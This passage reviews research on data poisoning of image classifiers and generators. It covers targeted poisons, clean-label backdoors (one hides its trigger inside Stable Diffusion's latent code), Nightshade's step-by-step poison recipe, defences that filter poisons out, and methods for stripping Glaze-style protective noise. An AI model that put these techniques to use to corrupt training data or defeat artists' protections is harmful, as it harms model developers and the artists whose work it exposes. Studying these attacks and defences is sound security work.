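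Geiping and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 16/255, chose ten targets at random, and trained eight new victim networks for each target. The victims gave the target the attacker's label in 90% of runs, and their accuracy on other images fell by only about 0.1 percentage points. Under the same conditions, MetaPoison succeeded in 42.5% of runs. The objectives of Bullseye Polytope and feature collision succeeded in 3.75% and 1.25%, and such low rates are expected because both methods were designed for fixed features.

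On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned (roughly 600) and changes limited to 8/255. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose network they did not know. They had to allow changes of up to 32/255 and tried only one target. The wrong label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs and ranked first in one.

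With the poison fraction still at 1%, the success rate per target fell to 65% when the attack aimed at two targets at once and to 36% when it aimed at four.

### How the success rates hold up

Most of these success rates come from experiments by the attacks' own inventors, who used different networks, limits and targets. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated the original settings for several attacks, then changed one part of the setup at a time. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials in its original setting and Convex Polytope in 88%. With random crops and flips of the training images, which are standard practice, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. When the victim used a different type of network from the attacker's, both rates fell below 20%.

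Some of the poisoned images were also more visibly altered than the attacks' inventors had suggested. The original feature collision attack has no hard limit on the size of the perturbation, and in one example it made a picture of a cat unrecognisable.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a common benchmark that limited perturbations to 8/255 and ran 100 random trials per attack. For the tests with fixed features, they placed 25 poisons among 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. For training from random weights, they placed 500 among 50,000 and averaged the results over three types of network.

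| Attack | Fixed features, network known | Fixed features, network unknown | Training from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

A clean model would sometimes give the target the attacker's label by mistake, so success rates of 1% or 2% mean the attack had almost no effect. Only Bullseye Polytope against a known network and gradient matching against a network trained from random weights look like serious threats on this benchmark. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope also worked against a network trained from random weights, succeeding 44% of the time compared with 32% for gradient matching, though these rates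 come from only 25 trials.

The 26% for gradient matching is far below the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reported. The smaller limit and the victim's network each explain part of the gap. In their own run of this benchmark, poisons made with a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against that network, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and 8% against VGG11, an older design. When they used two networks of each type to make the poisons, the rate against VGG11 rose to 35%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can therefore partly compensate by making the poisons with several types of network.

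Later replications against ResNet-18 found higher rates. Han and colleagues report 75% at a limit of 8/255, 95% at 16/255 and 100% at 22/255. They ran only 20 trials per setting, so the standard error of the first figure is about ten percentage points, which is probably too small to explain the whole difference from 45%. Details of training may account for the rest. Xu and colleagues found a similar mean of about 79% for planes. These results suggest that gradient matching usually works when the attacker knows the type of network and can poison 1% of the data, but its success rate varies too much between experiments to summarise in one figure.

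The poison fraction isn't a consistent measure of an attacker's strength. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed without any common trend.

These attacks are also hard to use in practice because they aim at one exact image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues merely mirrored the target, feature collision succeeded in 7% of trials. Geiping and colleagues give the example of a smuggler who poisons a luggage scanner's training data so that it will pass one particular bag. The smuggler would need to predict almost exactly what picture the scanner will take, or find poisons that work for many views of the bag.

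### Which targets are easy

Xu and colleagues tried to predict from clean training alone which targets an attack would succeed on. They trained 100 networks without poisons for 40 epochs (passes through the data) each, and recorded the fraction of times each test image got its correct label across all epochs and runs. If an image scores near 1, networks learn it early and rarely get it wrong afterwards.

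They then took the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in every CIFAR-10 class and used gradient matching to push each one towards all nine wrong labels. Each attack was tested on eight victim networks, for a total of 72,000 runs. For planes, the attack succeeded in 47% of runs on the high-scoring images and 94% on the low-scoring ones. The success rate was 22% for a car image with a score of 0.9988 and 99% for another with a score of 0.0275. Clean networks already misclassified the second car most of the time, so an attack was hardly necessary.

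An attack's success depends more on an image's history during training than on the model's final confidence. Xu and colleagues selected images of planes that the finished model classified correctly with near certainty but had classified less stably during training. The attack succeeded on 90% of these, against 47% of planes that had been stable throughout. Shafahi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2018. Their attack worked on 70% of the planes that their network classified with the least confidence and on 53% of randomly chosen ones.

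The attack's success also depends on which wrong label the attacker chooses. The attack got pictures of ships classified as the easiest wrong label in 93% of runs and as the hardest in 67%. Xu and colleagues try to predict such differences by computing the gradient of the loss for the wrong label and measuring how large a single step along it must be to flip the clean model's prediction. A longer step should mean a harder attack. This held for most classes, but for horses the label that needed the longer step was easier to induce.

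For the most stable images, raising the fraction of poisoned training data from 1% to 5% increased the attack's success rate only from 64% to 73%. Unstable images remained vulnerable to far fewer poisons. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or 50 images, the attack still succeeded on 66% of the unstable dog images tested, compared with 26% of the stable ones.

The stability score works best at its extremes. For 200 planes chosen at random, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so it explained about 2% of the variation. The correlation was stronger for Bullseye Polytope, at −0.511. The score failed on TinyImageNet, where in one test the least stable images were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had not learned this dataset well enough for their training histories to be informative.

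They recommend reporting success rates on the hardest targets, since a strong attack should work on those too. But a defender has more reason to worry about the easiest targets, because an attacker who can choose a target will pick an easy one.

### Backdoors without visible tampering

A backdoor is less specific to one image, because any input with the trigger should get the label the attacker chose. It is hard to make the model learn the trigger without changing any labels. If an attacker only adds a small pattern to pictures of frogs, the model can recognise the frogs as usual and ignore the pattern. Early clean-label backdoor attacks therefore also perturbed the pictures to make their subjects harder to recognise, before adding the pattern, so that the model had to rely on it.

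The two early methods in the benchmark table did badly, but later ones are much stronger. Han and colleagues tested four that poison 10% of one CIFAR-10 class, which is 1% of the training set. The poisoned models gave the attacker's label to between 90% and 94% of the test images with a trigger. Some of these attacks gain their extra strength from a careful choice of which images to poison, and another from optimising the trigger.

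Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, attack training sets that developers have enlarged with generated pictures. They found that triggers added to the pixels of these pictures work poorly, so they placed the trigger inside the image generator instead. Their generator, Stable Diffusion, represents a picture as a compressed array z before turning it into pixels. They replace z with (1 + w)z + b and train w and b so that a substitute classifier assigns the result to the attacker's class. The later stages of generation help hide the change. This method raised the success rate by 46.43% on average, with almost no loss of accuracy on normal images. The attack requires control over how the pictures are generated, and Xiang, Zhao and colleagues assume that the substitute has the same architecture as the victim's model.

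### Defences and how they fail

**Data augmentation.** Random crops and flips weaken a poison because the victim's network rarely trains on the exact picture the attacker prepared. In Geiping and colleagues' tests, gradient matching succeeded every time without augmentation and 32.5% of the time with it. When the attacker also applied random crops and flips while making the poisons, the success rate rose to 91%.

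Feature collision leaves an obvious trace because it gives a poisoned image of a frog the features of a plane. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposes comparing each training image with its nearest neighbours in feature space and removing it if most of them have a different label. Gradient matching doesn't move poisons towards the target in feature space. When Geiping and colleagues applied an outlier filter to a heavily poisoned class, it removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisons, compared with the 200 expected from removing images at random.

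Han and colleagues' results for the nearest-neighbour filter are harder to interpret. With gradient matching at 8/255, the filter caught only 19 of the 500 poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. Test accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 89.7%, although the filter removed only 0.4% of the training images. Removing so few images should not lower accuracy by five percentage points, so some other difference between the training runs may have lowered both numbers. The filter therefore probably doesn't account for the whole fall in the success rate.

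Filters can also discard too many clean images. EPIC, which drops images whose gradients are unlike those of the others, reduced the success rate of gradient matching to 5% with perturbations limited to 16/255. But it removed about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images, and only around 60 of these were poisons.

Adding noise to the parameter gradients during training can mask the poisons' contribution. Geiping and colleagues tested this with the kind of noise used in differentially private training, but pushing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points. They limited the size of gradients per batch rather than per sample, so their version lacked the formal guarantee of differential privacy. They also found that an attacker who knows the noise level can counter this defence effectively by adding similar noise while making the poisons.

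**Cleaning from verified examples.** Han and colleagues assume that an investigator has already confirmed a few poisons, and they search for others that resemble them. They train a network on a separate dataset to place similar pictures close together, then compare every training image with 22 verified ones: two clean images from each of the ten classes, and two poisons. An image's score is

score = Σ over verified poisons of exp(τ · similarity) / Σ over all verified images of exp(τ · similarity)

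and they remove it if the score is at least 0.5. The constant τ determines how much the closest matches count. Suppose that τ is 13 and that an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.7 to all 20 clean images. Its score is then about 0.57, just enough for removal. If it were equally similar to all 22, its score would be only 2/22, or 0.09.

On CIFAR-10 this method caught at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average while removing no more than 2% of the training set. Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope then failed in all 20 trials at each limit, and gradient matching succeeded at most once in 20. However, zero successes in 20 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. With gradient matching, test accuracy again fell by about five percentage points, so the drop in success may not be entirely due to the cleaning. This uncertainty doesn't affect the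 catch rate, which is much higher than that of the other filters.

The method did less well on TinyImageNet, where it found about half of the poisons and reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 30% to 10%. One of the four backdoors still worked on 46% of triggered images after cleaning, down from 94%.

The method's main weakness is that it needs confirmed poisons. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered pictures but correct labels. An investigator might find the first poisons by tracing a known wrong prediction, but standard influence estimates often fail at this. The method also needs clean examples from every class. When Han and colleagues ignored class in picking them, it wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of around 200. They have not tested the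 method against an attacker who deliberately makes the poisons unlike one another, which would undermine the assumption that a few known poisons resemble the rest.

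## Experiments with perturbations that make a model worse overall

Indiscriminate poisoning has had effects ranging from almost nothing to a useless model. Much of the difference comes from how much of the data the attacker controls. Some experiments poison a few per cent of the training set, so the poisons have to outweigh a large majority of clean samples. Others add noise to nearly all of the data, usually to stop anyone from training a useful model on it. Small perturbations do little harm to image classifiers if most of the data are clean, but a great deal if almost none are. Image generators seem to be more vulnerable.

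### Poisoning a few per cent of the data

Someone who can edit a network's weights directly can easily ruin it. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) gives the example of a small network that reads handwritten digits. A direct edit that changed the weights by at most half their original size lowered its accuracy by about 25 percentage points. One of the strongest earlier poisoning attacks changed the weights by more than that but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for poisons that would make training produce the same bad weights as the direct edit.

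Their method, gradient cancelling, relies on the fact that training stops changing the weights where the total parameter gradient is zero. The attacker first picks a set of bad weights. The clean data have a mean gradient g_clean at these weights, and ordinary training would follow it to somewhere better. The attacker then crafts poisons whose mean gradient at the same weights, g_poison, cancels it:

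g_clean + ε · g_poison ≈ 0

Here ε is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean samples. The attacker starts from copies of random training images, keeps their labels, and changes the pixels step by step to bring this sum as close to zero as possible. The bad weights stay fixed, so the attacker doesn't need to retrain the model while making the poisons. If the gradients cancel, training on the mixed data can settle at the bad weights, but it may settle elsewhere because a deep network has many points where the gradient is zero.

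The earlier least-squares fit of y = wx to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) shows how extreme such a poison can be. Suppose the attacker wants w = 0.5 instead of 1. At w = 0.5, the squared-error gradients of the three points add up to −14, so one added poison has to contribute +14 to cancel them. If its label is 1, its input must be about 4.87, whereas a clean point with that label would have an input of 1. With an input of 1.1, the poison would contribute −0.99, which pushes w back towards 1.

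In least-squares regression, a single poison can balance any amount of clean data if it is extreme enough. Lu and colleagues prove that classifiers resist more, because the pull of each poison in the relevant direction has a limit. For logistic regression with two classes, the attacker can reach the bad weights θ only if

ε ≥ (θ · g_clean) / 0.28

If θ · g_clean is 0.14, for example, the attacker needs at least one poison for every two clean samples, however extreme the poisons are. The threshold is lower for less confident models, so halving all the weights of a logistic regression makes them easier to reach without changing the predicted classes. With 3 poisons per 100 clean images of digits, halving the target weights increased the drop in accuracy from 23 to 44 percentage points.

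For deep networks a similar bound is necessary but may not be sufficient. Lu and colleagues chose bad weights for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that lowered its accuracy from 94.95% by 21.69 points. The two-class formula suggests that reaching them would take 129 poisons per 100 clean images, while the bound that strictly holds for ten classes is about a quarter of that. Attackers who fall short of the threshold can still do damage, as the losses of accuracy in percentage points show:

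| Poisons per 100 clean images | Gradient cancelling | Earlier indiscriminate attack | Gradient matching, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.73 | 5.54 | 6.01 |
| 10 | 16.40 | 6.28 | 7.62 |
| 100 | 18.33 | 17.21 | 9.80 |

Pawelczyk and colleagues later used gradient cancelling to create poisons for their tests of machine unlearning. A CIFAR-10 model trained without the poisons reached 89.24% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 81.67% with 750 poisons, 77.20% with 1,000 and 69.62% with 1,250. The comparison probably understates the damage, because the unpoisoned model trained for only 10 epochs and the poisoned ones trained for 100. Further training on clean data restored most of the lost accuracy.

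However, these perturbations had no size limit. Pawelczyk and colleagues removed the limit because so few poisons are hard to make strong enough within one, and they acknowledge that such attacks "may not be realistic". Making the poisons also took about a week of computation. Even a loose limit weakens the attack. When Lu and colleagues kept the poisons within the range of values in clean images of digits, the loss of accuracy from 3 poisons per 100 clean images fell from 23 to 11 points for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 5.87 points for a convolutional network. A limit of 8/255 is far stricter than the one they used.

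The cancellation formula explains why small perturbations achieve so little here. With 750 poisons in a training set of 50,000, there are about 66 clean images for every poison. To cancel the clean gradient, the poisons' mean gradient must therefore be about 66 times as long as the clean mean and point the opposite way. But the poisons start as ordinary images, so their mean gradient is initially close to g_clean, and a small perturbation changes an image's gradient too little to reverse it and lengthen it this much. Targeted attacks avoid most of this difficulty because they need to change the prediction for only one image, which few clean samples may resemble closely. An indiscriminate attack has to overcome what the model learns about every class from thousands of clean samples.

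A more powerful attacker can do much more damage with few poisons. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, assume an attacker who sees the current weights and adds new poisons at every training step. The attacker works out which gradient would do the most harm, then constructs images that produce a gradient close to it. With as little as 1% poisoned data, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to chance. The images only had to contain valid pixel values, not resemble normal photographs. This is a worst case, because someone who plants pictures on a website before training begins cannot see the weights or revise the poisons.

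### Noise on nearly all the data

People who post pictures of themselves may want others to see them without anyone being able to train a model on them. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, developed noise for this purpose. Unlike the noise in adversarial examples, theirs lowers the model's loss:

minimise the mean of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over both the weights and the noise δ, with every entry of δ within 8/255

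The noise for CIFAR-10 is made by training a network for 10 steps, then adjusting each picture's pixels in 20 small steps that lower the loss. Both stages are repeated until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed pictures.

The noise works because a network learns little from samples that already have a low loss. With the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient at the output for the correct label has a size of 1 minus the probability the network gives that label. If noise raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.99, this gradient shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, so the picture's real content hardly affects the weights. The noise can also be the same for every picture in a class, which gives the network a shortcut. It can then reduce its loss by recognising the noise instead of the animal or vehicle. Test pictures don't contain the noise, so the network does badly on them.

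When Huang and colleagues perturbed the whole CIFAR-10 training set, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from about 95% to 19.93% with separate noise for each picture and to 16.42% with one pattern per class, where random guessing would score 10%. Noise made with this network also reduced the accuracy of three others. Random noise with a fixed pattern per class reduced accuracy too, but only after about 15 epochs, so a developer could avoid the damage by stopping training early. Random noise that differed from picture to picture did not prevent learning, which fits the earlier point that random effects mostly cancel.

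The protection depends on covering almost everything. With separate noise for each picture, the results were:

| Share of training images with noise | Accuracy, all images used | Accuracy, clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

Models trained on both the perturbed and the clean pictures did slightly better than models trained on the clean ones alone, so the perturbed pictures were not completely unlearnable. A company that had kept older, clean copies of only a fifth of the pictures could train on those alone and still reach about 84% accuracy.

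The noise can still stop a model from learning to recognise a single class if every training picture of that class contains it. When Huang and colleagues added noise only to the bird pictures, the network misclassified almost all clean pictures of birds and handled the other classes normally. They also trained a face recognition model on pictures of 10,575 people, with noise in all the pictures of 50 of them. The model recognised clean pictures of these 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. To avoid recognition this way, a person has to keep all clean photographs of themselves out of the training set, including any that friends have posted.

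Some changes to training weaken the noise's effect. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, raised accuracy to 58.51% when each image had its own noise, but only to 17.63% with one pattern per class. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images perturbed to raise its loss, raised accuracy to about 85%. Part of the remaining gap to 95% is probably due to adversarial training itself, which usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Tripling the noise limit to 24/255 lowered accuracy only to 79%.

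*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains why adversarial training works against the noise. The noise makes the loss small at the perturbed picture, but a further perturbation can raise the loss and give the network something to learn. The proposed remedy is noise that keeps the loss low after further perturbation too. But whoever trains the model can then look for another countermeasure, and the pictures' owners cannot change the noise in copies already downloaded.

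### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists face a similar problem with image generators, which produce pictures from written descriptions. To imitate an artist, a user can train an existing generator further on about 20 of the artist's pictures, which takes under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that perturbs the pictures before the artist posts them. During training, a generator converts each picture into a list of features and learns to predict these from the caption. The program changes the pixels slightly so that the features move towards those of a different style. The imitator's model then associates the artist's name with the wrong style.

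In surveys of more than 1,000 members of the artist community, 92% found the perturbations small enough not to spoil the work, and 93% rated the protection successful. Most of an established artist's work may already be online without protection, so Shan and colleagues also tested a case in which only a quarter of the pictures had the noise. The success rate was still 87.2%. By contrast, unlearnable examples did little damage even when 80% of the pictures had noise. One difference is that Glaze makes the model learn a wrong style, whereas error-minimising noise mainly prevents it from learning. Another is that artists can judge an imitation a failure after a change that would hardly affect a classifier's accuracy.

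*Nightshade*, from the same laboratory, attacks the generator that everyone uses instead of one person's imitation. Generators train on hundreds of millions of pictures or more, but Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that few of these pictures show any particular thing. In a widely used collection of 600 million captioned pictures, over 92% of the concepts they counted each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 pictures, or 0.04% of the collection. An attacker who wants to corrupt "dog" therefore only has to outweigh the pictures related to dogs, rather than the whole training set.

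Simply giving pictures of cats captions about dogs works, but it takes 500 to 1,000 pictures, and automatic checks can spot the mismatch. Nightshade makes better poisons in three steps:

1. Collect real pictures of dogs whose captions clearly concern dogs.
2. Ask a generator for "a photo of a cat" many times, to get typical cats that all teach the same thing.
3. Perturb each dog picture so that its features resemble those of a generated cat, within a limit on how different the picture may look to a person.

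The last step resembles the feature collision attack on classifiers, but here it trains the generator to associate the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

Shan and colleagues tested this on one generator trained from scratch and three existing ones that they trained further on 100,000 new pictures. With about 50 poisons, the generators produced the wrong thing 70–80% of the time, and with 200 poisons they did so more than 84% of the time. When the attacker made the poisons with a different generator from the victim's, 200 poisons still succeeded in 72–90% of cases. The effect also spread to related concepts. After an attack on one concept with 100 poisons, the failure rate was 85% for that concept, 76% for its closest neighbours and about the normal error rate, 5%, for distant concepts.

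These numbers are small partly because the training sets were small. In the generator trained from scratch, the number of poisons needed for a 90% success rate stayed at about 2% of the number of clean pictures of related things as that number grew. At that rate, attacking a concept with 240,000 related pictures would take 4,800 poisons. An attack on a generator already in use may need fewer, because the poisons then compete mainly with the clean pictures in the latest update.

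### Attempts to strip the noise

Shan and colleagues tested several defences against Nightshade. A filter for pictures with unusually high loss caught 47% of the poisons and wrongly flagged 10% of clean pictures. Checking whether captions matched their pictures caught equally few. Replacing all captions with automatic ones lowered the attack's success by less than 6%, because the poisoned pictures still looked like dogs and the new captions still mentioned dogs. All these defences leave the noise in the pictures that pass. Someone who wants to use protected art can also try to remove the noise.

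Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested this on Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They found that simply training the imitating model with a different standard script made Glaze protect much less well than its developers had reported, even without any attempt to remove the noise. They then tried four ways of weakening the noise. One, noisy upscaling, improves on a countermeasure that Glaze's developers had found ineffective. The developers had compressed each picture as a JPEG and then enlarged it with an upscaling model, which exaggerates the flaws left by compression. Hönig and colleagues replaced the compression with random noise, which the upscaling model had learned to remove, and the model removed much of the protection along with it.

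They imitated ten artists, using 18 protected pictures from each, and asked online workers to compare the results with imitations made from unprotected art. They concluded that simple methods could bypass all three tools, and that the best imitations were indistinguishable in quality from those made with unprotected pictures. The judges were not artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study that exposed weaknesses in the tools. Artists might have noticed more differences, but the people who buy an artist's work are often not artists.

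Glaze's developers responded by releasing version 2.1, which protects against the specific attacks in the study. They had earlier criticised another removal method, IMPRESS, because its inventors had relied on automatic scores instead of human judges and because it worked poorly on the art of contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues used human judges and included five contemporary artists to meet these objections. They argue that no update can solve the underlying problem, because an update protects only pictures that the artist posts afterwards, and an imitator can keep trying new methods on old copies indefinitely. They cite a 2021 study by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about protecting photographs from face recognition.

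LightShed, from 2025, made removal more automatic by training a network to reconstruct the noise in a protected picture and then subtracting it. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed works on Glaze and on noise like Nightshade's because these tools produce fairly regular patterns. But it has to learn those patterns from examples, and *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that it failed to remove Mist's noise effectively. General-purpose models that redraw a picture on request may not need such training. Participants in the same 2026 study judged that pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o fitted the intended concept better than those from LightShed or noisy upscaling in 87–100% of pairs.

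Nightshade's developers also argue that even if a company could detect the noise reliably, it would probably discard the pictures, which would keep them out of training as the artist wanted. This holds as long as detection is easier than removal. If a company can clean a picture with little computation, it has no reason to discard it, and the artist gains nothing. Cleaning billions of pictures would still take a lot of computation, so the noise may deter large-scale collection better than it stops a person who wants to copy one artist.

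### How much of the data the noise must cover

Shan and colleagues also tested whether many separate Nightshade attacks could ruin a whole generator. They used 100 poisons against each of a set of randomly chosen concepts. After attacks on 250 concepts, the generator's pictures were visibly worse even for prompts outside the attacks, such as "a person". A score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, compared with 0.20 for a model that produces random noise. The attacks used 25,000 poisons in total, or about a fifth of the data if the update again contained 100,000 clean pictures. The generator trained from scratch on a million pictures needed attacks on 500 concepts for similar damage, which at 100 poisons each would be about 5% of its data.

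The poisoned pictures in these experiments were a clear minority and had only small perturbations, yet they damaged the whole model. Error-minimising noise did no comparable damage to a classifier, even when it was added to 80% of the pictures. The kind of noise probably matters, since Nightshade's poisons train a model to make false associations. The structure of the data matters too, because a generator has to learn thousands of concepts, many of them from few pictures, and each concept can be attacked separately. Shan and colleagues suspect that the poisons also disrupt how the generator matches words to pictures in general, but they did not establish the cause.

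General abilities are harder to damage than knowledge of particular things. In Huang and colleagues' face recognition test, the model could rarely name the 50 protected people, but it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs of them showed the same person, because it had learned to compare faces from the other 10,525 people. It lost that ability only when Huang and colleagues added noise to every face in the training set. An attacker who can make only small changes to a classifier's training pictures can therefore hide one person or class by altering all of its pictures. To ruin the whole model, they would need to alter almost the entire training set and hope that the developer trains on the altered pictures as they are.

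## Theory of random noise as a test for dependence on training data

Huang and colleagues found that random noise does little to stop a network from learning, even when every training picture has its own noise added. But each weight update depends on the training inputs, so the noise still changes the weights slightly. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed Gaussian poisoning to detect these changes and so check whether machine unlearning has removed them.

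### The procedure

1. Choose P training samples at random. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, P is 750.
2. For each chosen sample (x, y), draw a noise vector ξ with one entry for every input value. Each entry comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ε².
3. Replace the sample with (x + ξ, y), and store both x and ξ.
4. Train the model as usual.
5. For each poison, compute the trained model's input gradient g at the clean input x, using the label y.
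6. Compute I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖), where ⟨g, ξ⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors.
7. Average I over all P poisons to get the Gaussian Unlearning Score.

Suppose an input has only two values, with g = (3, 4), ξ = (0.5, −0.2) and ε = 0.5. The inner product is 3 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.7 and the gradient has length 5, so I = 0.7 / (0.5 × 5) = 0.28. Dividing by ‖g‖ stops a few samples from dominating the average, because the model's input gradient is tiny for a picture it classifies correctly with near certainty and much longer for one it gets wrong.

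Adding the noise requires no optimisation and no knowledge of the network's architecture or training algorithm. Pawelczyk and colleagues put the computation at about half a minute for a ResNet-18, compared with half an hour for targeted poisons.

### The score of a model that never saw the noise

Consider a model that is independent of ξ, such as one retrained without the poisons. Its gradient g is then a fixed vector as far as the noise is concerned, and the inner product is

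⟨g, ξ⟩ = g₁ξ₁ + g₂ξ₂ + … + g_dξ_d

where d is the number of input values. Each term is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance gⱼ²ε². The terms are independent, so their sum is also normal, with mean 0 and variance ε²‖g‖². Dividing by ε‖g‖ brings the variance to 1, and I therefore follows the standard normal distribution. This holds for every g except zero, so it also holds when g varies between training runs, as long as it doesn't depend on ξ.

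The noise vectors of different poisons are also independent of each other, so for an independent model the average of P scores has a standard deviation of 1/√P, or about 0.037 for 750 poisons. A comment in the published algorithm gives the average a standard normal distribution, but an earlier version of the paper has the correct variance, 1/P.

Because this distribution is known exactly, the tester doesn't have to train extra models for comparison, as the strongest membership inference attacks do. Pawelczyk and colleagues checked the theory by pairing the gradients of a trained ResNet-18 with new noise that was not used in training. The scores had a mean of 0.013 and a standard deviation of 1.014, close to the predicted 0 and 1.

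### How the noise reaches the weights

One training step of linear regression is enough to show the mechanism. The model predicts w · x, with one weight for each input value, and its loss is the squared error. All weights start at zero. One of the n training samples is the poison (x + ξ, 1), and the others have labels yᵢ of 1 or −1. A step down the gradient of the mean loss gives

w = (2η/n) · (ξ + s), with s = x + Σ yᵢxᵢ over the other samples

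The weights now contain a scaled copy of the noise, added to a sum s that doesn't depend on it. The input gradient at the clean input is

g = 2(w · x − 1) · w

After one small step the prediction w · x is still below the label, 1, so g points in exactly the opposite direction to w. The learning rate cancels out of the score, which becomes

I = −(‖ξ‖² + ⟨s, ξ⟩) / (ε‖ξ + s‖)

The term ‖ξ‖² is the sum of the squares of the d noise entries, so it is always positive and usually close to dε². The term ⟨s, ξ⟩ is positive as often as it is negative. If s is much longer than ξ, the mean of I is about −dε/‖s‖. The other samples make s longer, which brings this mean closer to zero.

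The amount of dilution depends on how much the samples have in common. Suppose each input has 3,072 values of typical size 1, and ε = 0.5. If the samples' contributions to s point in unrelated directions, ‖s‖ grows with √n, and the mean score is about −2.8 for 100 samples and −0.28 for 10,000. If the contributions all point the same way, ‖s‖ grows with n, and the mean scores are about −0.28 and −0.003. Real pictures probably fall in between, since pictures of the same class share some features. A deep network can retain more of the noise than this model does, because it trains on each picture many times and has enough weights to fit individual pictures.

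### Why the score should be negative

To first order, the inner product is the difference between the loss at the noised input and the loss at the clean one:

⟨g, ξ⟩ ≈ ℓ(x + ξ) − ℓ(x)

The training set contains x + ξ rather than x, so training lowers the loss at x + ξ. If the model has memorised x + ξ, its loss should be lower there than at x, which makes ⟨g, ξ⟩ negative.

The earlier fit of y = wx to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) is a simple check. With clean data the line passes through (3, 3), so the input gradient there is zero. If noise of +0.1 moves the last input to 3.1, refitting gives w ≈ 0.979. The input gradient at the clean input is then −0.125, and its product with the noise is −0.0125. If the noise is −0.1 instead, w is about 1.022, the gradient is 0.133 and the product is −0.0133, so noise in either direction gives a negative product.

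The influence formula extends this to other models. Write M for its mixed derivative ∇x∇θℓ. The noise shifts the weights by about −(1/n)H⁻¹Mξ, and this shift changes the input gradient by −(1/n)MᵀH⁻¹Mξ. The resulting change in ⟨g, ξ⟩ is

−(1/n) (Mξ)ᵀ H⁻¹ (Mξ)

At a proper minimum the loss curves upwards in every direction, so this quantity can't be positive. The rest of the inner product comes from the gradient that the model would have had without the noise, and it averages to zero. Deep networks often don't reach such a minimum, and the noise may be too large for a first-order estimate, so for them a negative score is expected but not guaranteed.

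The measured score is indeed negative. A histogram in the appendix of Pawelczyk and colleagues' paper has a mean of −0.346 for a ResNet-18 trained with 750 poisons. But in the main text they describe the mean as positive when the model depends on the noise, and they use +0.346 in a later plot. They may have been thinking only of the size of the shift, or of their illustrative example in which g equals ξ, where the score is positive by construction.

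### What a shift of 0.346 can detect

The sign matters to anyone who wants to identify individual poisons. For scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted by μ, Pawelczyk and colleagues give the best possible true-positive rate as

TPR = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. To wrongly flag only 1% of fresh noise vectors, a tester has to set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations from zero. If the real poisons' scores are shifted towards the threshold by 0.346, they have to lie only another 1.98 standard deviations out, and 2.4% of them do. Chance would give 1%, so the test identifies very few single samples.

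This calculation assumes that the tester flags strongly negative scores. In their main text, Pawelczyk and colleagues flag scores far from zero in either direction, which lowers the rate to about 1.5%. A tester who took the positive sign literally and flagged only high scores would find 0.4% of the poisons, fewer than guessing would find.

The set as a whole is much easier to detect. The average over 750 poisons has a standard error of 0.037, so a mean of −0.346 lies about 9.5 standard errors from zero, too far to be plausibly due to chance. The next table shows how both kinds of detection depend on the size of the shift. The last column gives the number of poisons needed to detect the dependence from their average 99% of the time, with a 1% risk of a false alarm.

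| Size of the mean shift | TPR at FPR 0.01, single poison | Poisons needed to detect the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 2,165 |
| 0.346 | 2.4% | 181 |
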